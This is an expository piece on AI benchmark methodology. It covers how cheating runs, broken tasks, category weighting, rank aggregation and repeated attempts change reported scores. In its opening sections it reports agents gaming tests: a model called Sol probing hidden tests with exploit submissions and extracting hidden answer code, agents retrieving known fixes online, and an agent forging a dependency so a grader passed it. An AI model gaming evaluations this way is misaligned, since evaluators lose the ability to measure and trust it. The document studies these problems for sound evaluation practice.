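Sol often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one case, Sol included exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated on the same harness. METR published the estimate under all three treatments.

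| Cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| counted as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| counted as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work, which is too high to be a useful limit. Discarding the cheating runs left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. The Decoder reports that only five of the suite's 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, so there were few long tasks to begin with. With so few results on long tasks, the data barely constrain where the fitted curve crosses 50%. The 270-hour figure is far outside the range in which METR trusts the suite.

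The 11.3-hour figure looks the most solid, but it isn't a lower bound, because any exploit METR missed counts as a success. The figure could also be too low, since Sol may have been able to solve honestly some of the tasks on which it cheated. METR also thinks that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so a slightly different test might have given a different figure under the same rule.

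The choice of rule also determines whether Sol is behind Claude Mythos Preview, which METR had put at 16 hours or more, or far ahead of it. METR concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art, based on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. That is probably the best available judgement, but it relies partly on OpenAI's own scores because the independent measurement had failed.

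### Closing the loophole and running the test again

A fourth treatment is to remove the opportunity to cheat and repeat the run. This is practical for coding benchmarks because one common exploit is looking up the answer. Many of their tasks are bugs that a public project has already fixed, so an agent with internet access can find the fix.

In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain measured the effect for Cursor, a company that makes coding tools, using the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro, which come from real software projects. A second AI agent read Claude Opus 4.8's transcripts for all the tasks, without knowing which runs had passed, and judged that 63% of the successful runs had retrieved the fix. Jain then deleted each project's history and blocked the internet, except for a list of sites that supply software packages. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%,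 and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6's score fell by less than a percentage point.

These results show that counting cheating as failure can greatly understate a model's ability. If Jain had counted every run that retrieved the fix as a failure, Opus would have scored about 32%. It scored 73% when it couldn't access the fixes, so it could evidently solve many of the problems whose fixes it had looked up. Dan and colleagues found the same pattern with a frontier model that copied solutions from GitHub on 351 tasks it had solved. When they blocked GitHub, the model still solved 237 of them.

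Jain's study has weaknesses. Cursor has a commercial interest in the subject and promotes its own private benchmark as an alternative. The 63% depends on the judgement of an AI auditor, for which Jain gives no error rate. The size of the drop also depends on the prompts, since agents tried to cheat more when told to keep working. But the drop doesn't depend on the auditor, and the largest drop was for Cursor's own product. Dan and colleagues also cite a separate repair of the benchmark in which blocking leaks turned 186 of one model's passes into failures and 15 of its failures into passes. The main finding therefore seems sound, although the size of the drop will differ between models and set-ups.

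Blocking internet access can also reverse a ranking. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a related test, Composer 2.5 led Opus 4.6 by 2.8 points with internet access and trailed it by 4.5 without. An evaluator who wants to know how well agents use the web may prefer to allow access, but then the report shouldn't describe the result as a measure of bug-fixing ability.

A block doesn't end the problem either. Dan and colleagues saw agents forge a software dependency that they couldn't download. The forged dependency was outside the submitted patch, so these runs passed when the grader worked inside the agent's environment and failed when it applied the patch to a clean copy.

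### Broken tasks

A test can also fail a model that did the work properly. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and OpenAI judged 59.4% of them to have material flaws. In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests required implementation details that a correct solution didn't need. For example, one task's tests failed any solution without a function called `get_annotation`, a name that wasn't in the instructions. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the task description didn't mention.

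The 59.4% applies only to the 138 audited tasks, which OpenAI picked because a model kept failing them. About 82 of them were flawed, which is 16% of the full 500. The other 362 were not audited, so the share for the whole benchmark could be higher than 16%.

By September 2026 the top score on Vals AI's leaderboard was 97%, although no model could score above about 84% if those 82 tasks were truly impossible. Assuming the top model was tested on all 500 tasks, it must have passed at least 67 of the flawed ones. Memorisation is one likely reason. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its reasoning on one of them, the model recalled a parameter from later releases of the project. The tests required this parameter, but the instructions didn't mention it. A model that has seen the answer can therefore pass a broken task that a model with good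 reasoning fails.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation five months later in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter had flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of these broken (27.4% of the public tasks), while human engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI's estimate of about 30% falls between the two.

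Dan and colleagues went further, repairing or discarding 480 tasks (66%). They used a broader definition of a broken task. For 223 of the repaired tasks, the only specific change was to the grading files, such as running fewer irrelevant tests. The number of broken tasks in a benchmark therefore depends on whether "broken" means that a correct solution fails, a wrong one passes, or the grading could be more reliable.

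Mathematical benchmarks have similar trouble. Epoch AI once reported, from second reviews of a random sample, that about 1 in 20 FrontierMath problems needed correction. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version, released in June, fixed 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12, which together make up 42%. The errors had been there all along, so the rise from 5% to 42% mainly reflects a change in the reviewing.

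### When removing tasks biases the score

Removing a broken task makes a score more accurate if the reason for removal is a flaw in the task itself and the evaluator applies the same standard to every task, passed or failed. Looking for flaws only among the failed tasks can inflate the score.

The staff review the 147 failures of the model that passed 330 of 477 tasks, find 30 with ambiguous instructions and drop them. The score rises from 69.2% to 73.8%. If the same share of the passed tasks is ambiguous, about 67 of the 330, dropping those too would bring the score back to 69.2% (263 of 380). In that case, the whole gain came from reviewing only the failures. In practice, broken tasks are probably more common among failures, so part of the gain could be real, but nobody can tell how much without reviewing the passes.

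Reviewing failures also misses tests that are too easy. Of the 89 tasks that Dan and colleagues discarded, 33 had tests that skipped part of the work or checked incidental details. A function that did nothing could pass one task's tests. Dropping tasks like these can lower a score.

Removing the tasks that one model failed can also skew comparisons between models, because it helps that model most. If OpenAI had deleted its 82 flawed tasks and published new rankings, models that fail on the same tasks as o3 would have gained an advantage. OpenAI instead used the audit to argue for retiring the benchmark, and studying the remaining failures made sense for that purpose.

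Dan and colleagues audited every task and kept existing tests fixed instead of changing them to match the instructions. Before accepting an instruction repaired in the engineers' review, they asked an engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution to solve the task from the new text. On the finished set, the reference solution passes every task and an empty patch fails every one. However, part of the audit used runs by Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 to search for correct solutions that the tests had wrongly rejected, so defects that hurt those two models were the easiest to find. Opus 5 leads the new ranking with 99.4%. The team warns against treating small differences among the top systems as differences in capability.

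Terminal-Bench 4.0 removes tasks that every model passes. This is legitimate because it makes room to distinguish strong models, but it also lowers their scores without any change in ability. The revised benchmark is a new test, so the report should mark the break in scores as it would for a change of harness.

### Fixing the exclusions in advance

Before the first run that counts, the evaluator should write down which tasks are in the test, how crashes and timeouts are handled, how many re-runs each task gets, and what counts as cheating. Some problems will still be unexpected, as the forged dependencies presumably were. For these, a reviewer who doesn't know which model produced a run, or whether it passed, should set a new rule and apply it to every model. The report should give the score before and after the change.

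Outsiders also need to know which tasks reviewers removed. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, complains that OpenAI published its conclusions about both coding benchmarks without labels for the individual tasks, so nobody else can recompute a score using only the sound tasks. He wants every leaderboard to report what reviewers removed and to add a second score for the cleaner subset where one exists.

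The last step is to publish the counts and the score under each treatment that a reasonable reader might choose. Suppose 12 of the 330 passes in the 500-task example came from reading the hidden tests. A small table covers the possibilities:

| The 12 cheating runs | Score on tasks run | Bounds including the 23 missing tasks |
|---|---|---|
| counted as failures | 318/477 = 66.7% | 63.6% to 68.2% |
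| discarded | 318/465 = 68.4% | 65.2% to 69.9% |
| counted as successes | 330/477 = 69.2% | 66.0% to 70.6% |

A rival model that scored 75% on the full test would win under every treatment. If the rival scored 68%, the winner would depend on which treatment the evaluator chose.

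## Averaging over cases, categories and benchmarks

After deciding which runs count, the evaluator has to combine their results, and every method gives some kinds of test case more influence than others. The company's 1,000 harmful requests consist of 900 ordinary ones, involving things such as insults and petty scams, and 100 severe ones, involving things such as weapons and attacks on infrastructure. Model A refused 951 of the 1,000, and a rival, model B, refused 932.

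| | Ordinary (900) | Severe (100) | All requests | Average of the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 891 (99.0%) | 60 (60.0%) | 95.1% | 79.5% |
| Model B | 837 (93.0%) | 95 (95.0%) | 93.2% | 94.0% |

Model A leads by 1.9 points in one summary score and trails by 14.5 in the other, although both use the same 2,000 replies. The first is a *case-weighted average*, in which every request counts equally, so a category counts in proportion to its size. The second is a *category-weighted average*, in which every category counts equally, however many requests it contains. Both have the form

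$$S = \sum_c w_c\, p_c$$

where $p_c$ is the refusal rate in category $c$ and the weights $w_c$ add up to 1. With $n_c$ of the $n$ cases in category $c$ and $K$ categories in all, case weighting sets $w_c = n_c/n$ and category weighting sets $w_c = 1/K$.

Neither choice is neutral. Case weighting gives the severe requests a weight of 10% only because the staff happened to write 100 of them. Model A stays ahead as long as that weight is below 14.6%. Model A let through 9 ordinary and 40 severe requests, and model B let through 63 and 5. Model B therefore did less harm on this test if a severe failure is more than about 1.5 times as bad as an ordinary one (54 ÷ 35). Few people would dispute that letting through a request about a nerve agent is more than 1.5 times as bad as letting through a request for an insult.

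Under category weighting, whoever draws up the list of categories sets the weights. If the staff split the ordinary requests into insults and scams, the weight on severe requests falls from a half to a third, and model A's score rises from 79.5% to about 86% with no change in its behaviour. Category weighting also makes the score less precise. Half of the two-category score rests on only 100 requests, so model A's margin of error grows from about 1.3 points to 4.8.

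The separate rates are more informative than either average. Model A's overall lead of 1.9 points is within the margin of sampling error for a difference between two such scores, which is about 2 points either way. Its 35-point deficit on severe requests is well outside the margin of about 10 points for that category, so chance can't explain it.

### When the mix of cases changes

Weights cause a different problem when they change between two reports. Suppose a developer tests two releases of a coding assistant on 1,000 tasks each, but the second test has far more easy tasks.

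| | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First release | 490 of 500 (98%) | 350 of 500 (70%) | 84.0% |
| Second release | 864 of 900 (96%) | 60 of 100 (60%) | 92.4% |

The second release does worse on both easy and hard tasks, yet its total is 8.4 points higher, a reversal statisticians call *Simpson's paradox*. The total rose because easy tasks went from half of the test to nine-tenths of it.

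The developer can separate the two effects without rerunning any tasks if the case-level record labels each task as easy or hard. With the old mix of 500 and 500, the second release would score 78.0%, so performance fell by 6.0 points and the new mix added 14.4. Using the new mix for both releases gives a smaller fall, from 95.2% to 92.4%. The second release scores lower under any mix because it is worse in both categories, but the size of the fall depends on the mix.

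A Simpson reversal can't happen when both models are scored on the same cases, because a model that leads in every category then leads under any fixed set of weights. Models A and B change order with the weights because each leads in some categories. A Simpson reversal instead requires two different mixes of cases. This can happen when a benchmark gets new questions, when a developer compares this month's user traffic with last month's, or when the evaluator leaves out timeouts and one model times out mostly on hard tasks. In the last case, the models are scored on different tasks even though they were given the same ones.

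### Failures inside an overall rate

Researchers documented such failures well before current language models. The face-classification example in Burnell and colleagues' article goes back to *Gender Shades*, a 2018 audit in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial products on photographs grouped by sex and skin type. They knew which groups to compare, but the problem is harder when the group on which a system fails has no label in the data. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues described this problem in medical imaging soon afterwards and called it *hidden stratification*. A program that detected collapsed lungs on X-rays did better on patients who already had a chest drain, a treatment for the condition, than on untreated patients, who were the ones who needed a diagnosis. Splitting the results by diagnosis would not have revealed this, because both groups had the same diagnosis.

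Recent evaluations give similar examples, some stronger than others. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of AI agents run jointly by government AI institutes and offices from several countries. Two models attempted 156 tasks involving fraud or leaks of sensitive information in each of nine languages, and people graded the results. When the two models' results were combined, English looked slightly safer than the other languages, with a pass rate of about 40%. Separate results for each model showed this pattern only in the larger, closed model, not in the smaller, open-weight one. A customer who chose the smaller model for English-speaking users because of the combined result would have relied on the larger model's behaviour.

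The evidence for any one language is thin, because each model ran once and, with 156 tasks, the margin of error on a single pass rate is 7 or 8 percentage points. Seah and colleagues put more weight on patterns of behaviour than on exact figures. Fraud and leaks had similar overall pass rates, about 35%, but this doesn't mean that the agents were equally safe on both risks. The two sets contained different mixtures of malicious requests, hidden instructions and innocent tasks that an agent could handle unsafely. Refusing an innocent task, or failing to complete it for technical reasons, could also count as a failure.

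*BoardSafety* (Yang, Wang and Liu, 2026) gives a clearer case, because nearly every model failed badly on the same small category. It tested whether six small open-weight models could judge if an operation was safe for a particular development board, a circuit board used for prototyping electronics. For example, a 9-volt supply suits one Arduino board but exceeds the limit of another. The models could answer "safe", "unsafe" or "insufficient information". Of the 298 scenarios, 41 left out the quantity needed to decide, so "insufficient information" was the only right answer.

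When the prompt included the manufacturer's rules and asked for reasoning in four steps, the models scored between 46.3% and 69.1% overall, but only between 0% and 19.5% on the 41 underspecified scenarios. They answered that information was missing in only 0.3% to 4.0% of all scenarios. Because the underspecified scenarios make up less than a seventh of the test, a model could get every one of them wrong and still score 86% overall.

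The overall scores were poor as well, since a program that always answered "unsafe" would have scored 48.3%. The largest model had 12 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest systems. But Yang and colleagues also found that accuracy can merge two kinds of error with very different consequences. When they added the rules and the four-step reasoning, average accuracy rose from 40.8% to 55.7%. The share of unsafe operations that the models approved fell from 66.3% to 24.7%, while the share of safe operations that they rejected rose from 35.4% to 48.2%. That is probably a good trade for someone about to connect a power supply. A different change could produce the same rise in accuracy by making the models approve more operations, both safe and unsafe.

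Training can also move errors from one category to another. In *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026) trained three open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters to give less biased answers about gender, then tested them on nine attributes, including age, religion and disability. They used BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions in which only half of the contexts supply enough information to answer. For example, a question might describe parents choosing between a male and a female preschool teacher and ask which one is good at the job. Without more information, the right answer is that nobody can tell.

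The models' average scores over both kinds of context improved for most attributes. But in the ambiguous contexts alone, accuracy on physical appearance fell significantly in all three models, and Paraschou and colleagues also report declines for sexual orientation and disability. The two halves are the same size, so the average rises whenever one half gains more than the other loses. The ambiguous half matters more for bias, because a model that names a person there is either relying on a stereotype or guessing. A developer who checked only gender, or only the average for each attribute, would have counted the training as a success.

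### How low the worst category falls by chance

The obvious response is to publish every category and look at the lowest. With small categories, though, the lowest rate is partly bad luck.

Suppose a model's true refusal rate is 95% in each of 20 categories, so no category is weaker than the others, and an evaluation tests 50 requests per category. The expected number of failures per category is 2.5, but by chance the worst category will have 5.7 on average, which is an observed refusal rate of about 89%. In more than half of such tests, at least one category will score 88% or less.

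A report that divides its test into more categories will tend to show a lower worst-category rate, even if the models are identical. If the evaluator divides the same 1,000 requests into five categories of 200, the worst rate averages about 93%. In the 20-category test, a category needs at least eight failures (a rate of 84% or lower) before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, because luck alone produces a category that bad in only about 6% of such tests.

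This affects a result from QH-Bench, a Chinese-language benchmark of risky conversations with adolescents. In *Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 13 open-weight models 100 four-turn conversations each. Ten conversations covered each of ten mechanisms by which risk can build up, such as a user forming a relationship with the model and then appealing to its loyalty. An LLM judge scored each conversation from −2 (clearly enables the risk) to +2 (safe and helpful). In the median model, the average for the two weakest mechanisms was 0.73 points below the overall average. GLM-4-32B had the best overall average, 1.31, but its average for the two weakest mechanisms was 0.15.

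The published confidence intervals imply that a typical model's scores have a standard deviation of about 1.4. With ten conversations per mechanism, the two lowest of the ten averages would fall about 0.55 points below the overall mean by chance, even if all the mechanisms were equally hard. Chance could therefore explain most of the median gap, though not GLM-4-32B's gap of 1.16. When scores are pooled over the 13 models, the mechanisms differ by more than chance would explain. But every model was tested on the same ten conversations for each mechanism, so the difficulty may come from those conversations rather than from the mechanism.

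A result from the benchmark's single-turn questions is much more convincing. Fifteen of the 715 questions concerned offline meetings with online contacts, unfamiliar groups or adults, and all 13 models received negative scores on at least nine of them. The model with the highest single-turn average, InternLM2.5-20B, had negative scores on 14.8% of all the questions but on 12 of these 15. A gap that large is very unlikely to be chance, even for the worst of 50 subcategories. The rates may be too high, because the judge was stricter than a human annotator. The two disagreed on 40 of 150 checked items, and the judge gave the lower score on 38 of them. Wang and colleagues used only one annotator, so it isn't certain whether the judge or the annotator was right.

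An evaluator who finds a low score in one category should write new cases for it and test again. If the first result was bad luck, the new score will usually move back towards the average. If it stays low, the weakness is real, and the second score is the better estimate of its size because nobody selected it for being low. A low score in a category that the staff named in advance is stronger evidence of a weakness than the lowest score among 20 categories.

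### Combining benchmarks into an index

Combining different benchmarks requires more than choosing weights, because the benchmarks may use different units and some models may have no score on some of them.

When several benchmarks test the same skill, weighting all benchmarks equally gives that skill extra weight. *Vote'n'Rank* (Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2022), a set of methods for ranking systems, includes an option that gives each group of related tasks the same total weight. With seven tasks in groups of three, two and two, each task in the first group gets a third of its group's weight, and each task in the others gets half. Without the grouping, the skill with three tasks would supply three-sevenths of the total rather than a third. This is a form of category weighting, so the result still depends on the choice of groups.

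To put different units on one scale, an index often uses *min–max normalisation*. For each benchmark, it sets the lowest score in the table to 0, the highest to 1, and the rest in proportion:

$$x' = \frac{x - x_{\min}}{x_{\max} - x_{\min}}$$

When the limits for normalisation are the lowest and highest scores in the table, adding a model can change the order of the others. Suppose model P refuses 90% of harmful requests and averages 1.0 on a conversation test that runs from −2 to +2. Model Q has 80% and 1.3, and model R has 70% and 0.8. After normalisation, P gets 1.0 and 0.4, an average of 0.70, and Q gets 0.5 and 1.0, an average of 0.75, so Q ranks first. If model S is added, with 75% and −1.0, the range of the conversation test grows from 0.5 points to 2.3. P's 0.4 becomes 0.87 and its average rises to 0.93, while Q's average stays at 0.75. P now ranks above Q, although neither model's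 original scores have changed. Fixed limits, such as 0% to 100% and −2 to +2, avoid this because each model's normalised score then depends only on its own results.

Missing scores are harder to fix. Suppose a model scores 90 on each of six benchmarks and has no result on a seventh, where other models average 70. Leaving the seventh out gives the model an index of 90. Filling the gap with the average, a simple form of *imputation*, gives 87.1. If the model would really have scored 20, its index should be 80. Readers can't tell filled scores from measured ones unless the report marks them. As with unread replies, the report can give bounds. If the seventh score could be anywhere from 0 to 100, the index lies between 77.1 and 91.4.

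Even when a table is complete, its parts may not belong in one number, because averaging lets a high score in one category offset a low score in another. A developer with 100 for disclosure and 20 for safe behaviour averages 60, although disclosure doesn't make the model's replies less harmful. A geometric mean reduces the score to about 45 but still combines the two. *EvalSafetyGap* argues for reporting capability, behavioural robustness and governance disclosure separately, and compares ten models that way. This seems right for a safety report, since a reader who cares about one of the three can't work out that score from the total.

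Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which tracks general ability rather than safety, replaces the average with a statistical model. It estimates a capability $C_m$ for each model and a difficulty $D_b$ for each benchmark, together with a slope $\alpha_b$ that sets how sharply scores rise with capability. The values are chosen so that

$$\text{score of model } m \text{ on benchmark } b \;\approx\; \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

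If every slope is 1, a model with a capability of 1 has an expected score of 88% on an easy benchmark with a difficulty of −1 and 27% on a hard one with a difficulty of 2. Its average score would depend heavily on which benchmark it took, but its fitted capability would be about 1 either way. The method can therefore compare models that took partly different tests without filling in missing scores, as long as enough tests overlap. However, it describes each model by a single capability, so a model that is excellent at mathematics and poor at everything else gets a middling value, like a model that is middling throughout.

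### Rankings and Arrow's theorem

Another way to avoid the problem of units is to ignore the scores and use only the order of the models. A common version is the *mean win rate*, which is the share of the other models that a model beats on each task, averaged over the tasks. The mean win rate has a defect that an average of raw scores doesn't have.

Model X beats model Y on three of five tasks, so X leads with a win rate of 0.6 to Y's 0.4. A third model, Z, then joins the leaderboard. It comes last on the three tasks that X won, and finishes behind Y but ahead of X on the other two.

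| | Tasks 1–3 | Tasks 4–5 | Mean win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 1st | 3rd | 0.6 |
| Model Y | 2nd | 1st | 0.7 |
| Model Z | 3rd | 2nd | 0.2 |

Y now leads X by 0.7 to 0.6, although their task scores haven't changed and X still beats Y on three of the five tasks. Adding the new model changed the winner, even though that model finished last overall.

This also happens on real leaderboards. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) ranked 15 language models on each of the 57 subjects of MMLU by accuracy, response time and output length, averaged the ranks, and then added one more model. (Averaging ranks, known as the *Borda count*, puts models in the same order as the mean win rate.) In high-school world history, adding a Llama-2 model, the least accurate of the 16, moved Claude 3 Opus from third place to fifth, behind two models it had been beating. They found flips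 like this in 44 of the 57 subjects. Rofin and colleagues had seen the same thing on GLUE, an older language benchmark. They started with two randomly chosen systems and added the other 28 one by one. The Borda count reversed or otherwise changed the original pair's order about eight times on average, and the arithmetic mean never did.

One might hope for a better rule. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, for rankings alone, every rule has to give something up. Treat each task or metric as a voter who ranks the models. With at least three models and two voters, no rule can meet all of these conditions:

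- For every possible combination of individual rankings, it produces one complete and consistent ranking, so that if X is above Y and Y is above Z, then X is above Z.
- If every voter puts X above Y, the overall ranking does too.
- The overall order of X and Y depends only on how the voters order X and Y, and not on where they place other models.
- No single voter always decides the result.

The mean win rate violates the third condition. Majority voting on each pair of models satisfies the third condition but violates the first, because the results can form a cycle. In MMLU's formal logic subject, GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length. Each model loses to another by two metrics to one, so there is no winner. Gordienko and colleagues searched for such cycles among sets of three metrics and found them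 in 51 of the 57 subjects.

Arrow's theorem doesn't rule out averaging scores, because scores contain more information than ranks. Averaging scores avoids the flips in ranking only if a point on one benchmark is worth a known number of points on another.

The theorem also demands a rule that works for every possible combination of rankings, and real metrics tend to agree more than that. Gordienko and colleagues tested three patterns of agreement, any of which guarantees that majority voting gives a consistent ranking (the first two need an odd number of metrics):

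- *Single-peaked* rankings: the models can stand in one line, for instance from small to large, such that each metric has a favourite spot and likes models less the further they are from it on either side.
- *Group-separable* rankings: in any set of three or more models, all the metrics agree on some way of splitting the set into two groups, with each metric placing one group entirely above the other.
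- Nearly identical rankings: any two metrics disagree about at most one pair of models.

At least one of the patterns held for all 57 subjects in 46.5% of the 3,486 combinations of models and metrics checked. The patterns are sufficient but not necessary for a consistent ranking. Majority voting gave a consistent ranking more often, in 93.7% of the individual subject results, compared with 66.6% for random rankings.

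The favorable results come mostly from cases where the metrics nearly agree. When every metric was a version of accuracy, such as exact match with or without extra text, single-peakedness held for all subjects in 99% of combinations, but a reader hardly needs a combined ranking of such similar metrics. With one accuracy metric and two efficiency metrics, where a reader does need one, single-peakedness held for 39.8% of subject results and majority voting was consistent for 80.8%. The patterns were also less likely in larger sets of models, and the randomly chosen sets contained only three to five models, far fewer than a typical leaderboard.

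If majority voting produces a cycle, Gordienko and colleagues suggest looking for one model that beats every other. If there isn't one, the evaluator can report a shortlist, the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it, and readers can choose from it according to what matters most to them. A shortlist is less satisfying than a ranking from 1 to 20, but it avoids imposing an order that the data don't support. On OpenML, a collection of machine-learning datasets, 40 of 80 datasets gave a full ranking, 21 gave only a clear winner, and 18 of the remaining 19 gave a shortlist.

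### When a mean score is enough

Oh (2026), in *Position*, a paper about claims to be "state of the art", agrees that mean scores help people find good models, but denies that a higher mean shows one model to be superior to another. This partly supports the practical view that a buyer who has to choose one model can usually choose the one with the best average. But a school that picks a chemistry tutor by its average over 57 subjects may get a model that is weak at chemistry.

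To measure how often the broader claim fails, Oh took ten public leaderboards covering language, vision, speech, tabular data and time series, and compared the top models in pairs. For each pair, Oh asked whether the model with the better average also passed three tests:

- *Effect size*: the average difference between the two models, divided by the standard deviation of the differences across tasks, is more than 0.2.
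- *Win rate*: the leader is ahead on more than 60% of the tasks.
- *Breakdown point*: to cancel the lead, someone would have to remove more than 20% of the tasks, choosing the ones that favour the leader most.

The share of pairs that failed at least one test ranged from 39.5% on the MMLU leaderboard to 74.7% on a forecasting leaderboard. Across all ten leaderboards, about 52% of the 1,702 pairs failed at least one. The forecasting leaderboard's failure rate was 74.7% when the metric was squared error, which lets one unusual dataset dominate the average, and 61.5% when it was absolute error, with the same models and datasets.

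It is easy to read too much into these figures. Oh compared all pairs among the top 20 models (14 for forecasting), including pairs such as the 12th and 13th, where nobody claims state of the art. Some pairs fail because the two models are practically equal, which isn't a fault in the average. The second and third tests also overlap. They are equivalent if every win and loss is the same size, because a leader that wins 60% of the tasks then loses its lead once 20% of them are removed. On the MMLU leaderboard, however, failures were most common among the top ten, where people do make such claims, and the first and second models differed by only 0.08%. The paper makes a good case against reading "first on average" as "better", but it doesn't show that averages mislead most buyers.

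Whether a mean is enough for a buyer depends mainly on its weights. Suppose that in the company's own traffic only one harmful request in 1,000 is severe, instead of one in ten. Model A would then refuse about 99.0% of harmful requests and model B about 93.0%, so model A looks much better by the plain average. But model B still does less total harm if one severe failure does more harm than about 170 ordinary ones combined. Two companies that weight the average by their own traffic and their own view of the harm can therefore choose different models. A company that refuses to trade severe failures against ordinary ones at any ratio can set a separate minimum refusal rate for the severe category.

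Each of these readers needs more than the 95.1% total. Oh recommends plain wording, such as "ranks first on this benchmark", and reporting the win rate and effect size, which requires no new experiments. For a safety test, the counts for each category are even more useful. Printing "891 of 900 ordinary, 60 of 100 severe" beside the total takes one line and lets readers apply their own weights.

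## Summarising repeated attempts and rare failures

In the test so far, model A has answered each request once. Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so a model may refuse a request in one run and comply with it in the next. An evaluator who runs every test case several times learns more, but must combine several results per case into one number.

### Three rates from the same runs

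Let $p_i$ be the probability that a single run at test case $i$ has the outcome of interest, such as a solved task or a harmful reply. With $n$ test cases and $k$ independent runs of each, the usual summaries are

$$\text{single-run}=\frac1n\sum_i p_i,\qquad \text{any-of-}k=\frac1n\sum_i\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right],\qquad \text{all-of-}k=\frac1n\sum_i p_i^{\,k}$$

| Rate | Question it answers | Who needs the answer |
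|---|---|---|
| Single-run | How often does one attempt succeed? | a user who takes the first reply |
| Any-of-k | Does at least one of k attempts succeed? | someone who can retry and recognise a success |
| All-of-k | Do all k attempts succeed? | someone who relies on the system without checking it |

An agent with a 90% chance of success on each run of every task succeeds in all eight runs of a task only 43% of the time ($0.9^8$). A weaker agent with a 40% chance succeeds at least once in eight runs 98% of the time (its any-of-8 rate) and in all eight runs 0.07% of the time (its all-of-8 rate). A report that gives only the 98% makes the weaker agent look better than the stronger one.

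Any-of-k success is useful only to someone who can pick out the successful attempt. A programmer with a thorough set of tests can do that, but a patient who asks the same medical question eight times can't. In a test of harmful requests, the attacker can usually retry, so the any-of-k rate of harmful replies measures the model's exposure to repeated attempts. Subtracting that rate from 100% gives the share of requests that the model handles safely in all k attempts.

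An evaluator with more than $k$ runs per case can use all of them. If $c$ of $m$ runs had the outcome, the any-of-k estimate for that case is

$$1-\binom{m-c}{k}\Big/\binom{m}{k}$$

which is the share of all possible selections of $k$ runs that contain at least one such run. With 2 harmful replies in 20 runs, the any-of-10 estimate is 76%. Putting the observed 10% straight into $1-(1-p)^{10}$ gives 65%, and that shortcut is too low on average.

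### The same average with different ten-run rates

The average failure rate over single runs doesn't determine the rate over several runs, which also depends on how the failures are spread across prompts. For example, two models can each fail on 1% of runs, one by failing 1% of the time on every prompt, and the other by failing 20% of the time on 5% of the prompts and never on the rest.

| | Average failure rate | Prompts that fail at least once in ten runs | Prompts that fail in both of two runs |
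|---|---|---|---|
| Failures spread evenly | 1% | 9.6% | 0.01% |
| Failures concentrated | 1% | 4.5% | 0.2% |

The concentrated failures are easier to fix because they come from the same few prompts, but they are worse for anyone whose work involves those prompts.

If runs are independent, the average $\bar p$ still sets limits:

$$\bar p^{\,k}\;\le\;\text{all-of-}k\;\le\;\bar p\;\le\;\text{any-of-}k\;\le\;1-(1-\bar p)^k$$

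Model A let through 4.9% of the requests in a single run each. Over ten runs, the share that gets through at least once could be as low as 4.9%, if the same 49 requests always succeed and the others never do, or as high as 39.5%, if every request has the same chance of getting through. One run per request can't narrow that range. Running each request just once more would help, because if the failures are concentrated in a few requests, those requests will tend to get through again.

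When harm has a graded score, the average can also hide severe cases. Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, prove that keeping the average below a limit $\mu$ still allows almost $\mu/\tau$ of the cases to exceed a severe level $\tau$. In their proof, that share of cases scores just above $\tau$ and the rest score zero. On a scale from 0 to 1 with an average of 0.05, nearly 10% of cases could score above 0.5. They recommend limiting the share of cases above $\tau$ rather than limiting the average.

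### The gap between 50% and 80% time horizons

A time horizon also depends on the reliability required. Claude Mythos Preview's horizon is at least 16 hours at 50% reliability but only about 3 hours at 80%.

Both figures come from one fitted curve of success against task length. With $h$ for the 50% horizon and $\beta$ for the slope, the 80% horizon is

$$t_{80}=h\cdot 4^{-1/\beta}$$

Taking 16 and 3 hours at face value gives a $\beta$ of about 0.83. The same curve would put the 90% horizon at a little over an hour and the 99% horizon at about 4 minutes. These are extrapolations, and a test suite with even a few broken tasks couldn't measure 99% reliability. But they show how much shorter the horizon is for a user who needs the work to be right nearly every time.

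An 80% horizon of 3 hours describes average success across three-hour tasks. The model may always complete some of these tasks and never complete others, in which case retrying won't help. The 3-hour figure is more useful to someone delegating work, but the 16-hour figure may be more useful to someone assessing danger, because a person with bad intentions can discard the failures. If attempts are independent, a 50% chance of success per attempt gives an 87.5% chance of at least one success in three attempts.

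### What zero failures in 300 runs can show

Safety tests often find no failures at all. If the true failure rate is $p$ and the runs are independent, the chance of $n$ clean runs is $(1-p)^n$. The usual upper limit is the rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

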